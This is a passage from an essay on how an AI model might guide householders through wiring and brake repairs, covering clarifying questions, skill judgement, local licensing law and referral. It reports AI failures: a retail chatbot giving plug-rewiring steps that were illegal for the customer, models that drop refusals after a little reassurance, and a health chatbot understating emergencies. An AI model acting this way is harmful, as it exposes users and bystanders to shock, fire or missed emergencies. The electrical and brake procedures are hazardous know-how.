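The second hold point comes before the user opens the fitting. The assistant asks the user to turn off the main switch and report what is written beside it. The user writes, "Ok it's off, next." The assistant holds back the next step and asks again what is written there. "Nothing, it's just the switch by the door," the user replies. The assistant explains why that isn't enough and directs the user to the electrical panel. When it asks what has lost power, the user replies, "Everything, even the fridge."

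This fits the main switch. There are no solar panels, battery or generator. The user's son is upstairs, so the user tells him about the work and tapes over the switch. The assistant also asks what the ladder is standing on. It's on a rug, so the user moves the rug.

The third hold point comes before the user touches any metal. The assistant gives the steps for proving the circuit dead, and the user reports "nothing on any of them". The assistant then asks what the tester did when the user checked it on the proving unit afterwards. The user says it lit up, which shows that the tester still works, so the job can go on.

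Before a user replacing a light loosens any wires, the assistant asks for a photograph of the connections. The photograph shows three cables, but the assistant had assumed there was only one. Two probably carry the supply in and out, and the third probably goes to the wall switch. The assistant withdraws its plan to match the wires by colour, because joining them that way could cause a short circuit when someone turns on the light. It asks the user not to disconnect anything yet and to photograph the new light's terminals.

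The new light has a separate terminal for the supply that continues to the next room, so the user can continue. If it didn't, the assistant would tell the user to put the old cover back before restoring the power, and to have an electrician look at the wiring. The user labels each wire with its old position, tests the loose ends again after separating them, and moves them to the new light.

The assistant pauses the repair one last time before the user closes the fitting. It asks for a photograph that shows the earth connection, then asks whether any wire moves when the user tugs it gently. No wire moves, and the user fits the cover, warns the son and restores the power. Finally, the assistant asks whether the wall switch now turns the light both on and off.

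### Asking too little and asking too much

The assistant in this example asks about a dozen questions, which many users would find too many. Alexa users often gave up after it failed to understand them once or twice. Suppose each question drives away 2% of users, who then do the job alone. A dozen questions would drive away more than a fifth of them. If going ahead alone counts as a loss of 50, as in the earlier calculation, each question adds an expected loss of 2% × 50 = 1. This raises the loss from the voltage test from 3.5 to 4.5, and the test is still clearly worthwhile. Questions with a small benefit are not, so the assistant should drop those first.

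Most general models still ask too few questions. Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, introduced AskBench, which includes 400 questions with key facts removed. Before answering, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 each obtained all the missing facts only 12% of the time. Zhao and colleagues trained a small model by rewarding questions about the missing facts and penalizing early answers. It obtained all the missing facts 68% of the time, up from 21%, and its accuracy rose from 33% to 62%.

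The training also made the model ask unnecessary questions. On another test, which mixed vague and clear requests, the original model answered every clear request directly, but the trained model did so only 63% of the time. All the reported shares are multiples of one-eighth, so there may have been only eight clear requests, too few for the exact figure to mean much. An increase in unnecessary questions is still plausible, because the training penalized answering too early two and a half times as heavily as asking a pointless question.

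Pu and colleagues found that models differ a lot in how much they ask. On one set of tasks with missing information, the chance to ask questions raised the success rates of GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by the same 32 percentage points, but GPT-5.2 asked about twice as many questions. Frequent questions helped on software repairs, where GPT-5.2 gained 22 points, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked and gained nothing.

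Developers can change how often an assistant asks questions with a one-sentence instruction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions in 300 attempts when told that the user was waiting to help and that it shouldn't guess, but 124 when told that the user was very busy. When it asked fewer questions, it recovered less of the performance it had lost to missing information. So an instruction not to bother people would be a poor default for an assistant that helps with wiring.

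Simulated users answered the questions in both of these studies, and they don't lose patience partway through a repair as real people might. Bean and colleagues repeated their medical experiment with a model playing the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than the real people did, and their scores didn't predict which scenarios real people would find hard. The two studies are therefore better evidence about which models ask questions than about how many questions a householder will tolerate.

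Asking better questions can reduce how many the assistant needs to ask. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained a model to ask about the details that would matter most to the result. In 456 sessions, 76 people then used the trained and untrained versions to recreate reference images. With the trained version, people got closer to the reference image, answered fewer questions and finished sooner. Ranking questions by how much a missing answer would matter also suits repairs, where, unlike in a picture, a wrong detail can hurt someone.

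Questions can also make people less careful. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock. For half, the assistant asked two questions about their preferences before answering. These people were more satisfied, which is some evidence that questions don't put users off, although they were paid to finish and couldn't simply leave. They also spent less time reading the answers, an average of 55 seconds compared with 81 for the other half. When an answer broke one of the stated requirements, they accepted it unchanged 52% of the time, compared with 39% for the other half.

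People accepted 60% of the answers that contained a mistake about a subject the assistant had asked about, against 43% when the mistake was elsewhere. Someone who has just answered a careful question about the breaker may likewise assume that the assistant has dealt with it, and so skip the voltage test. The questions in this experiment were about preferences, so a question that sends the user to look at something might have a different effect. The assistant can guard against misplaced trust by saying what the user's answer hasn't established, for example, "That sounds like the right switch, but only the tester can show whether the wires are dead."

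## How can the assistant judge what the user is able to do?

The user in the hall bought the right tester, but the assistant still had to find out whether they could use it. Most users will sum up their own ability with a phrase like "I'm pretty handy." This is the easiest evidence to get, but it is weak.

### The parts of skill

Skill at a repair includes knowing the procedure, handling the tools, recognising danger and knowing when to stop. People can have one of these without the others. Someone who has watched a video may know the order of the steps but not how firmly to tighten a terminal. A joiner may be excellent with a screwdriver but not know that a neutral wire can become live when disconnected.

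Recognising danger depends heavily on experience with the particular kind of job. According to a book on learning from the National Academies Press, experts notice features and patterns that novices miss, but their knowledge is tied to the circumstances in which it applies. Twenty years of repairing cars may therefore be little help in recognising the dangers of a ceiling repair. Whether someone stops when they know of a danger also depends partly on temperament. The Tasmanian man who fell from his ladder knew about the chock but hadn't bothered to use it.

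| Part of skill | Someone who lacks only this | Question that may reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing the procedure | A joiner who has never opened a light fitting | "What will you do once the cover is off?" |
| Handling the tools | Someone who can recite the steps but has never held a two-pole tester | "What does the tester do on the proving unit?" |
| Recognising danger | A neat worker who finds an extra cable and thinks nothing of it | "What looks different from what you expected?" |
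| Knowing when to stop | Someone who notices scorched insulation and carries on | "What would make you put the cover back and leave it?" |

### Dunning and Kruger's students

The best-known research on self-ratings tested students rather than people doing repairs. In *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, Kruger and Dunning (1999) tested Cornell University undergraduates on humour, logic and grammar and asked them to rate themselves. The table shows the results for the lowest-scoring quarter on each test. Someone at the 12th percentile outscored roughly 12% of people.

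| Test | Students tested | Actual percentile | Percentile they gave their own ability | Answers they thought were right | Answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging jokes | 65 | 12th | 58th | Not asked | Not applicable |
| Logic | 45 | 12th | 68th | 14.2 of 20 | 9.6 |
| Grammar | 84 | 10th | 67th | 12.9 of 20 | 9.2 |
| Logic puzzles with cards | 140 | 13th | 55th | 5.5 of 10 | 0.3 |

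Kruger and Dunning argue that people need the same knowledge to judge an answer as to produce it. After the card puzzles, they gave half the students a short lesson in logic and then asked everyone to mark their own answers. Low scorers who had the lesson lowered their estimate from 5.3 correct answers to 1.0. Low scorers who were given an unrelated task raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3.

### How much of the pattern is statistical

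Much of this pattern would appear even if weak and strong students were equally good at judging themselves. People tend to rate themselves above average. If every student guessed the 65th percentile, the bottom quarter, who actually average about the 12th, would overestimate themselves by about 53 points, and the top quarter would underestimate themselves by about 22. Luck exaggerates the pattern through regression to the mean, because some students score badly on a bad day but rate themselves by their normal standard.

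McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Skill and self-knowledge*, reduced the effect of luck by ranking 151 people on one set of puzzles and measuring their self-estimates on another. They also asked for a confidence rating after each of the 90 puzzles in the second set. Poor performers were appropriately less confident than good ones. Nearly all of the Dunning–Kruger pattern, in which poor performers overestimate themselves, came from their low scores rather than a special lack of insight.

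Chris Dawson and David de Meza argue in University of Bath's *New research turns the Dunning-Kruger effect on its head* that the most able people are the most overconfident. According to 1News' *Why overconfidence so often leads to success in life* (2026), they grouped people by the score each person expected instead of the score they got. People who expected high scores did better, but also overestimated themselves more.

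An assistant is in the same position, since it sees the user's rating of their own ability but not their actual score. If Dawson and de Meza's result holds for repairs, a user who claims nine out of ten is probably more capable than one who claims five, but also overestimates their ability by more.

The Dunning-Kruger effect is still debated. *Revisiting the Dunning-Kruger Effect* (Adamecz, Ilieva and Shure, 2025) combined 18 ability tests taken in childhood, which should reduce the influence of luck, and still found the original pattern.

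One part of Kruger and Dunning's account, that low scorers are worse at telling which of their own answers are right, has held up fairly well. Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, repeated the logic and grammar tests with about 4,000 people each, and this difference best explained the results. McIntosh and colleagues also found that poor performers' confidence was less informative about individual answers, but attributed this to weaker ability at the puzzles themselves. Under either explanation, "I'm sure I've connected that correctly" is least reliable from the users most likely to have connected it wrongly, so the assistant should ask for a photograph.

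Kruger and Dunning thought people overestimate themselves at some tasks but not others. Most people know they can't rebuild an eight-cylinder engine, because they have no idea where to begin. Wiring may be similar. The Pennsylvania Association of Realtors' *How Confident Are Americans About DIY Home Repairs?* found that 71% of homeowners listed electrical repairs among those they felt least confident about. Many also turn to YouTube, which the association says raises their confidence. A video can give someone just enough knowledge to feel able to do the job, and an assistant's list of steps could easily do the same.

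### Amateurs' confidence against what they know

Few studies compare amateur repairers' confidence with their tested ability. The Day, an American newspaper, reports a survey by the home improvement site Porch.com in which 69% of millennials called themselves at least somewhat handy, compared with about 61% of baby boomers. The survey found that young homeowners' knowledge and experience didn't always match their confidence, but it didn't involve observing any repairs.

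In its *Asbestos Awareness Survey 2025* (2026), Australia's asbestos agency, ASSEA, asked 1,614 people to rate their knowledge of asbestos, answer ten true-or-false questions and look at ten photographs of building materials. People who claimed more knowledge generally scored higher on the questions, so the ratings gave some indication of what they knew.

Of those who said they knew "a lot" about asbestos, only 38% knew that an ordinary dust mask doesn't protect against it. Random guessing would have done better, which suggests that many of them believed that it does. Such a person would put on the mask, feel safe and start sanding. An assistant that heard only "I know about asbestos" would have no reason to mention masks.

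The photographs were harder, and only 37% of people thought that moulded cement siding was likely to contain asbestos. Every photograph showed a material that may contain it, so someone who answered "probably" each time would have got full marks. The test therefore measured caution as well as knowledge. Among people who had renovated a home themselves or were doing so, 14% were very confident that they could identify such materials, compared with 4% of people with no DIY experience or plans. Nobody can reliably identify asbestos by eye, so being very confident suggests that a person overestimates their ability.

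### Better evidence than a rating

A question is useful if capable and incapable users answer it differently. Suppose half the people who ask about changing brake pads could do it safely. If 60% of that half and 45% of the others say they are confident, the chance that a user who says so could do the job safely is only 57% (0.60 ÷ 1.05), up from 50%.

Suppose the assistant instead asks what the brake pedal did after the user's last pad change. If 80% of the safe users and 10% of the unsafe ones remember that it sank until they pumped it, a correct answer raises the chance that the user is safe to 89%, and any other answer lowers it to 18%. These invented numbers illustrate how much more the assistant can learn from a specific question.

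Psychologists who study hiring have generally found that structured interviews, tests of job knowledge and samples of work predict performance better than years of experience do. An assistant can use rough versions of all three.

The assistant can ask about the last similar job and what went wrong, because people who have really done a repair usually remember problems such as a seized bolt or a missing clip. Their answer can also reveal poor judgement, as when an experienced user casually describes working under a car held up only by a jack.

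Owning tools is weaker evidence of skill, since anyone can buy a torque wrench. A missing tool is more informative, because a person without axle stands can't safely work under a jacked-up car, however much they know.

A small task is often the best evidence of what a user can do, provided that a mistake would be harmless. Before the hall user opens the light, the assistant can ask them to try the tester on the proving unit and report what it does. Before anyone lifts a car, it can ask them to find the jacking point marked in the handbook and photograph it on the car. Each task tests only one part of a user's skill, however, so someone who can follow the handbook to the jacking point might still not notice soft ground.

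### How people work out what a partner knows

People make these judgements constantly and quickly in conversation. In *References in Conversations Between Experts and Novices*, Isaacs and Clark (1987) had one person describe a set of postcards of New York scenes so that a partner, who couldn't see them, could put a matching set in the same order. Some participants knew the city well and others didn't, and partners had to discover this about each other as they talked.

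People discussing pictures of a city's buildings could tell almost immediately whether their partner knew the city. If someone named a building and the partner asked whether that was the one with the slanted top, the speaker could tell from the question that the name alone wasn't enough. People who knew the city used names with partners who also knew it, and relied more on what the picture showed with partners who didn't. Some of the partners who didn't know the city then began to use the names themselves.

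Partners also use fewer words to refer to something as they build common ground. In *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation* (Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, 1992), one pair needed 54 words to settle on a figure the first time, 11 by the third round and four by the sixth.

An assistant can gauge what a user knows by using a trade term and noting the reply. If it asks whether the caliper's guide pins slide freely, "one's a bit sticky" suggests the user is familiar with them, while "what are those?" shows that the assistant should describe the part. A plain "yes" is weak evidence of familiarity, and in text the assistant can't hear the hesitation that it might notice in speech.

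When judging a user's ability, the assistant also has to discount words that it supplied itself. A user who writes "guide pins" after reading the phrase in the assistant's last message may have just learned it there.

### When more explanation makes things worse

Instructions that help a beginner can hinder an expert. *The Expertise Reversal Effect* (Kalyuga, Ayres and colleagues, 2003) reviews experiments on this, some with trainees learning to read electrical wiring diagrams. Beginners learned more when the diagram had written explanations on it. Once they had gained experience, they did better with the diagram alone.

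The usual explanation is that people can hold only a few things in mind at once. A beginner needs the text to make sense of the diagram, but an experienced person already understands the diagram and has to use attention comparing the text with what they know. Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* describes a recent analysis by Tetzlaff and colleagues that pooled 176 results from 60 studies of almost 6,000 people. It supported the effect, with beginners learning more from extra help and advanced learners from less.

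These studies measured learning, not injuries, so they are a better guide to how much an assistant should explain than to which checks it can skip. The retired mechanic who died in Victoria didn't need to be told what an axle stand is for, but the question about the ground was still worth asking.

The assistant can begin with one action per message and say what the user should see afterwards. When the user has reported several results correctly, it can combine the harmless steps and leave out definitions. It should return to full detail when the job reaches a part the user hasn't done before, or when they report something unexpected. If it remembers users between conversations, "has changed front brake pads on this car" is a safer note to keep than "experienced", because the assistant might later take "experienced" to include unrelated work, such as repairing a ceiling.

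### "I'm an electrician"

An assistant can't confirm that a user is an electrician. Even if a user gives a valid licence number, it may belong to someone else. A real electrician may also lack the relevant experience, because someone who wires factories may rarely see old house lighting, and wire colours differ between countries.

ASSEA's survey suggests that people who say they have worked in a trade are much more confident about their knowledge of asbestos than other people, but only slightly more knowledgeable. The 338 people who said they worked or had worked in a trade were about three times as likely as everyone else to say they knew "a lot" about asbestos (57% against 18%), but they averaged 8.2 out of 10 on the quiz, compared with 7.7 for everyone else. The group included every trade, so specialists might have done much better.

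The assistant can reasonably let a user's claim to be an electrician guide its vocabulary while keeping the hold points. It might ask, "What did you read between line and earth?" An electrician who has proved the circuit dead can answer in seconds. Someone pretending will struggle, and the assistant can then explain the test without accusing the user of lying. If the claim alone removed the checks, users would soon learn to make it, including those who only wanted a faster answer. Whether the law lets the user do the work is a separate question.

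### Tired, hurried, alone or very young

A user who showed skill last month may be less capable tonight if they are tired. After about 17 hours awake, people do as badly on some laboratory tests as they do with a blood-alcohol level of 0.05%. People who sleep too little for many nights also tend to stop noticing how much their performance has declined, so "I'm fine" is poor evidence that a user is alert enough for the repair.

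The assistant can ask when the user needs the job finished and how long they have been working. If they are running late, it can point out the next stage at which they could safely stop until morning. Working alone may not make a skilled person more likely to make a mistake, but it means nobody is there to lift the car or switch off the power if they do. Slow or muddled replies may mean the user is tired, though they may also mean the user is typing with greasy hands.

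Some ambulance call-handlers have found that a child may follow instructions very well. This is dangerous in a repair, because a child may carry out a step without questioning it and may not feel able to stop. The assistant often won't know the user's age, but it can notice a remark about school or a parent being at work and ask whether an adult is there. If it has good reason to think the user is a child, it should stop guiding the repair and ask them to leave everything alone and get an adult, though they can still read out a model number. Wrongly treating an adult as a child may irritate them, but that is much less serious than guiding a child into a fuse box.

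### Brake pads for two people who are both "seven out of ten"

Suppose Priya and Tom both want to replace the rear brake pads on the same model of car, and both rate their skill with cars as seven out of ten. The assistant asks them the same questions.

| Question | Priya | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| What was your last brake job? | Front pads on this car, when a guide pin had seized | None, but he has changed the oil and watched three videos |
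| What did the pedal do afterwards? | It sank until she pumped it | He doesn't know |
| What will hold the car up? | Two axle stands on concrete | The jack from the boot |
| Is the parking brake a lever or a button? | A button, "but the pads are the same as the front" | A button |

Priya's answers about the pin and the pedal would be hard to give without having done the work. Her last answer shows the limit of that experience. The button means electric motors work the parking brake, which on this car acts on the rear wheels. She has to put the parking brake into a service mode before pushing the pistons back, or she may damage it. The assistant therefore gives her a short list for the wheels and pads, and full instructions for the parking brake.

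Tom may be just as careful as Priya, but he has no stands, so the assistant asks him to keep the car on its wheels until he has a pair. Meanwhile, it gives him the harmless task of finding the jacking points and the service mode in the manual and sending photographs. He gets both right, which is good evidence that he can follow instructions, but not that he can handle a caliper.

Once Tom has borrowed stands, the assistant guides him one step at a time. It asks for a photograph before he removes the old pads, so he has a record of how they sit, and another before he puts the wheel back on. Priya gets fewer explanations and sends only the second photograph.

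Service mode also releases the parking brake, so both of them have to chock the front wheels before they start. Neither had mentioned chocks. Priya then adds that it is nine at night and she needs the car at six. The assistant asks whether she has the new pads and grease for the pins on hand, because she can't drive the car with its brakes taken apart. She has the pads but no grease, and decides to wait until Saturday.

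## When should the work go to a professional?

Priya and Tom can legally change their own brake pads in most places. Wiring laws vary much more, and some prohibit even a skilled householder with the right tester from replacing a ceiling light. The assistant therefore has to find out what the law allows before it considers whether the user could do the job safely.

### What householders may do to their own wiring

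Queensland has some of the strictest rules on electrical work. In its Electrical Safety Act, the Queensland Government (2002) defines this work broadly, to include installing, replacing, repairing and testing electrical equipment. Nobody may do or supervise it without a licence, apart from a few groups such as apprentices. The definition excludes tasks that people with no electrical expertise can do safely, such as changing a fuse or a light bulb. The Queensland Government's *Don’t do your own electrical work* lists some jobs that need an electrician, including replacing a light switch or the plug on an extension lead, and gives a maximum fine of A$40,000 for individuals.

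Licensed work is work that the law reserves for people with a licence or registration. Queensland's definition includes testing, so checking that the hall light's wires are dead appears to be licensed work there too. An assistant that asked a Queensland user to open the fitting and test the wires as a safety check would therefore be guiding illegal work. It is also unclear whether giving instructions in real time counts as supervising.

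New Zealand is much more permissive. WorkSafe New Zealand, the safety regulator, says that people who own and live in a home may replace its switches, sockets and light fittings. They may also install a new circuit if a licensed inspector tests the finished work and connects it. On the switchboard, they may replace only fuses. Landlords and tenants may not do electrical work in a rented property unless they are registered electrical workers.

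In England, Planning Portal's *Building Regulations* lists three jobs that householders must report: installing or replacing a consumer unit (the main electrical panel), adding a new circuit, and altering the wiring around a bath or shower. They can do these jobs themselves, but Which? Trusted Traders' *Electrical installation regulations* says they must first notify building control, the service that enforces building rules, and pay for an inspection. They don't have to report other wiring work. The list in Wales is longer and includes adding to a kitchen circuit.

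In Washington State, people don't need a licence to do electrical work in a home they own. The Washington State Legislature's *Exemptions from RCW 19.28.161 through 19.28.271* makes exceptions for new buildings intended for rent or sale, and for property the owner offers for sale within 12 months of getting it. Washington L&I, the state's labour department, says homeowners doing their own electrical work must usually buy a permit before they start. The Washington State Legislature's *Electrical work permits and fees* waives the permit for some like-for-like replacements, including lights in single-family homes and up to five switches or sockets.

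| Place | Replacing a ceiling light | Adding a new circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Queensland | Licensed electrician only | Licensed electrician only |
| New Zealand | Owner who lives there | Owner who lives there, but an inspector tests and connects it |
| England | Householder, usually without notice | Householder, after notifying building control and with an inspection |
| Washington State | Owner, without a permit if the new light is like for like | Owner, with a permit and an inspection |

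Before guiding any wiring work, the assistant needs to know where the home is and whether the user owns it and lives there. The country alone is not enough, because Wales differs from England and some Washington cities issue their own permits. The assistant should also look up the current rules instead of relying on its training. WorkSafe Queensland's *Classes of licences*, for example, already refers to a regulation made in 2026.

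### Structural alterations

The law on structural work mostly controls plans and inspections, and often lets owners do the work themselves. Spokane, Washington, lets homeowners apply for permits for construction work they do themselves. In England, removing a load-bearing wall needs building control approval, and work on a listed building needs separate consent. New Zealand generally requires consent for altering a load-bearing wall, though owners can apply to do restricted building work on their own homes. Queensland requires approval for structural changes, and owners who do the work themselves need an owner-builder permit for jobs above a set value.

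In Queensland, a person with the right approvals may take down a wall that holds up a bedroom but may not replace the plug on an extension lead. The law limits which repairs an assistant should guide, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous they are.

### The Bunnings extension lead

Around the start of 2026, a Queensland customer asked the chatbot of the Australian hardware chain Bunnings how to replace the plug on an extension cord. The retail journalist Harry Booth reports that the chatbot replied with six steps. It would have been illegal for the customer to follow them, even if every step was correct.

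Gen Elliott, Bunnings' chief information officer, said that customer safety was the company's first priority and that it had immediately strengthened its safeguards so that the chatbot would refer any request about electrical, plumbing or other licensed work to a qualified tradesperson. The company also put a notice above the chat box that the advice was general. A spokesperson said there is a small risk that any AI model will answer incorrectly.

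The rule is easy to find. Bunnings' DIY advice site lists this job as electrical work. Queensland also requires shops to put "Don't DIY" signs beside certain electrical goods, and WorkSafe Queensland's *Don't DIY warning signs* says this applies to online shops too. A customer who gets the steps from a chatbot may never see the sign.

Referring every electrical question to a professional is a safe policy in Queensland, but it would be too broad in New Zealand, where the law lets householders fit plugs to flexible cords. The difference may soon matter to Bunnings, which has since launched a new assistant, Buddy, to replace its old chatbot, and planned to bring Buddy to New Zealand during 2026.

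The launch announcement promotes Buddy as a guide to multistep projects, but Bunnings states in its terms of use that Buddy's DIY guidance "does not constitute advice" and asks customers to verify it with professionals. The terms don't specify which jobs are illegal. Inside Retail (2026) reports that Australia's consumer regulator has warned businesses about penalties for misleading AI answers, so the terms may not fully protect the company either.

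A better reply would have been to suggest throwing the damaged lead away and buying a new one from the shop, which is legal and cheap.

### Work that is legal but dangerous

If the law allows the user to do a job, the assistant still has to judge whether they should. It should consider how badly someone could be hurt, whether the user can check the result, whether a mistake would stay hidden, whether the user could undo it, and who else it could hurt.

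| Job | Worst likely harm | Can the user undo a mistake? | Can the user verify the result? | Could a mistake stay hidden? | Who else could it hurt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a tap washer | Water damage | Yes | Yes, by turning on the tap | Rarely | Almost nobody |
| Replacing a ceiling light | Fatal shock or fire | Until the power is back on | Mostly, with a two-pole tester and a look at the earth connection | Yes, if a connection is loose | The household |
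| Changing brake pads | Crash | Until the car moves | Mostly, from the pedal and a slow trial | Yes, until hard braking | Passengers and other road users |
| Releasing a suspension spring | Death or serious injury | No | No, the harm comes first | No | Anyone nearby |
| Removing a load-bearing wall | Collapse | Hardly | No | Yes, for months | The household, and sometimes neighbours |

Severity matters most, but it also matters whether the user can detect the danger in time. Working on a ceiling light can kill, but the user can test for the main danger before touching anything. If a mistake could kill and the user has no good way to detect it in time, a professional should do that part of the job or at least check it. Adding up points for each column would be misleading because several minor concerns could outweigh one fatal danger.

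Existing laws reflect some of the same considerations. Washington exempts certain low-voltage circuits, such as those for garage doors, because their failure does not inherently endanger life or property. Its exceptions for homes built to rent or sell, or sold soon after purchase, protect people who will live with wiring they never saw installed. Queensland's regulator warns that DIY electrical faults may show up only when something else goes wrong, and can harm anyone who later uses the equipment. For example, someone who borrows a badly wired extension lead has no reason to suspect the plug.

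A job can also change category after it has begun. WorkSafe New Zealand describes a fatal accident in which a homeowner had wrongly wired some light fittings. It warns that the wire colours in a new light may not match those in the house. It advises owners to consult a licensed electrical worker if they can't verify the connections, or if the new light has an earth terminal and the house wiring has no earth. The user in the hall can check for an earth wire only after taking down the old light, so the assistant should warn at the start that the job may end with a call to an electrician.

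### Stopping, pausing and sharing the work

A referral means telling the user that a professional or the emergency services should take over. "Call an electrician" is incomplete, because the user also needs to know how soon to call and what to do until someone comes.

The user should stop immediately if there is a burning smell, a car shifts on its stands or a ceiling begins to sag. The assistant should then first explain how to make the situation safe. WorkSafe New Zealand tells people who think they have made a wiring mistake to make sure the main switch is off and then call an electrician. The Western Australian Government's *Electrical safety warning* about a light kit that could give people shocks told owners to stop using it immediately.

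A step meant to make the situation safe must not bring the user closer to the danger. Turning off the main switch is normally good advice, but not if the panel is on fire or standing in water. In that case, the user should get everyone out and call the emergency services.

If the work is sound so far but the user can't verify it, they can pause for an inspection and perhaps continue afterwards. New Zealand law requires an inspector to test a new circuit before connecting it. In Washington, the owner must request an inspection within three working days of finishing or one working day of turning on any part of the work, whichever comes first. The user should book the inspection before covering anything up.

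Sometimes a professional needs to do only part of the job. A Queensland householder may cut the opening for a wall oven and fit the oven into its cabinet, but an electrician has to connect it. The householder still has to watch for cables when cutting. Sharing the work can reduce the bill, but some electricians won't certify work they haven't seen from the beginning, so the user should ask the electrician before starting.

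### When a referral does less harm than guidance

Referring a user does not guarantee that a professional will do the job. Suppose r is the chance that the user follows the referral and F is the cost of using a professional, including the delay. Hg is the expected harm if the user does the job with guidance, and Hu is the expected harm if they do it without guidance. Guiding the user has an expected loss of Hg, while referring them has an expected loss of rF + (1 − r)Hu. The assistant should refer the user when

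Hg > rF + (1 − r)Hu.

With the invented values Hg = 30, Hu = 60 and F = 10, the expected loss from a referral is 10r + 60(1 − r), or 60 − 50r, where r is the probability that the user calls a professional. This is below 30, the expected loss from guiding the user, only when r is above 0.6. If r is below 0.6, guiding the user does less harm.

Make-safe steps can change whether referring or guiding does less harm. Suppose the referral also tells the user to turn off the main switch, and half of those who ignore the referral still do this, reducing their expected harm from 60 to 20. The average Hu is then 40, and the break-even value of r falls to one third. If half of users follow the referral, its expected loss falls from 35 to 25, so referring does less harm than guiding.

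When F < Hg < Hu, the break-even value is (Hu − Hg)/(Hu − F). The table applies this formula to other invented numbers.

| Situation | Hg | Hu | F | Refer when r is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling light, with a good tester and hold points | 3 | 30 | 10 | Never |
| The example above | 30 | 60 | 10 | 0.60 |
| The same, with a make-safe step | 30 | 40 | 10 | 0.33 |
| Load-bearing wall | 250 | 300 | 40 | 0.19 |

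Guidance removes so much of the danger from the ceiling light job that the remaining risk doesn't justify the cost of an electrician. It barely helps with the wall, because neither the assistant nor the user can calculate the load from a conversation, so a referral is the better choice there even if four in five users ignore it.

F can include more than the bill, such as the cold for someone who would have to wait three weeks without heating. For someone who can't afford a professional, r is close to zero. Hg and Hu should also include harm to other people, or the formula will favour whatever suits the user.

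### Whether to help people who will go ahead anyway

Nobody has good figures for r, which is one reason people disagree about refusing to help. According to WorkSafe Queensland's announcement of a campaign against DIY electrical work, Queenslanders do such work 20 times in their lives on average, and had done it four times in the past year. These figures are rough, since four times a year would add up to 20 in only five years, and people may have forgotten older jobs. They still suggest that a lot of illegal wiring work goes on despite the ban, and someone who has already decided to do it gains little from being told to hire an electrician.

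Robert Wachter, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, made a similar argument about medicine when he told Riddle that professional care is hard to afford and that chatbot advice is much better than no advice or advice from a second cousin. Similarly, a householder without the assistant may turn to a video made for another country's wiring.

The best argument for refusing is that guidance may encourage people to do jobs they would otherwise have hired someone for. The formula covers users who are asking now, but not those who take up a job later because they have heard that the assistant will guide them. Suppose, using the same invented numbers, that guidance reduces expected harm from 60 to 30 for each of 100 people who would have done the job alone, a total reduction of 3,000. Each person who does the job with guidance instead of hiring a professional raises expected harm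 from 10 to 30, an increase of 20. Guidance therefore does more harm than good overall if more than 150 people make that switch.

A firm rule about which jobs go to a professional is harder to argue with. Some models refuse a dangerous instruction but comply after a little reassurance, and a model that decides case by case will sometimes decide wrongly. People who later live with amateur wiring never agreed to the risk, and an insurer may refuse to pay for a fire that illegal work caused.

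There is little evidence on whether licensing rules reduce injuries. In 1981, the economists Sidney Carroll and Robert Gaston compared American states and found more accidental electrocutions where there were fewer electricians per head, and fewer electricians where licensing was stricter. Perhaps more people do their own wiring when electricians are scarce, but states differ in many other ways, and the data are old. Morris Kleiner and Kyoung Won Park later studied American electricians from 1992 to 2007 and found that stricter licensing raised electricians' pay but had little effect on their injuries. Neither study tested a ban on householders doing their own wiring.

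Comparing deaths in Queensland and New Zealand wouldn't settle the matter either, because the two places differ in the age of their houses and in how many have safety switches, which cut off the power when current leaks to earth. The case for Queensland's ban has to rest mainly on how severe and how well hidden wiring mistakes can be, since there is not yet a measured fall in deaths to support it.

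For licensed work, the most defensible policy is to withhold the repair steps but help with everything else. The assistant can name the rule, give a make-safe step, explain the particular danger and suggest the cheapest legal alternative. If the user insists on going ahead, it should repeat the make-safe step and still withhold the repair steps, or users would soon learn that insisting works. This policy will probably leave some people less safe than full guidance would have. The case for it would be much weaker if better data showed that r is very low and that guidance prevents most of the harm.

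If the user can legally do the work, the assistant should guide them through it using hold points, where they stop and check the work before continuing. But it should refer the work to a professional if a mistake could kill someone and the user has no good way to detect it in time.

### Chatbots that understate an emergency

An assistant also has to judge correctly how urgent a problem is. In medicine, researchers have tested whether chatbots send people to hospital when they should. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes a test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health assistant. Researchers wrote 60 patient scenarios, and three doctors decided how urgent each one was. The researchers then presented each scenario in 16 versions, changing details such as the patient's race or whether someone played down the symptoms.

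ChatGPT Health did well on textbook emergencies such as strokes, but it understated the urgency in 52% of its responses to emergencies. In an asthma case, it identified early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised waiting. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, playing down the symptoms shifted the advice towards less urgent care, with an odds ratio of 11.7. An odds ratio of that size would raise a one-in-ten chance of less urgent advice to more than half. A user who writes "my mate says the crack is nothing" when asking about a repair may shift a model's advice in the same way.

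The 52% figure is less reliable than it looks. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out that it comes from only four of the 60 scenarios, covering two illnesses. Of the 33 understated responses, 28 were about asthma. When they gave the same four scenarios to six other models, the error rate depended heavily on the form of the question and answer.

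| Form of the question and answer | Emergencies understated |
|---|---|
| The original test's wording and answer format | 17% |
| Message in a patient's words, answered in prose | 50% |
| The same message, answered with one letter | 21% |

The scorers classed all the prose answers that counted as errors as advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and none told the patient to stay at home. But many told the patient to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if a test result was bad or they couldn't do the test. Across all 60 scenarios, 60% of the prose answers made more urgent care depend on something the patient had to check or report. A doctor judged two sampled answers to the emergency scenarios appropriate and safe.

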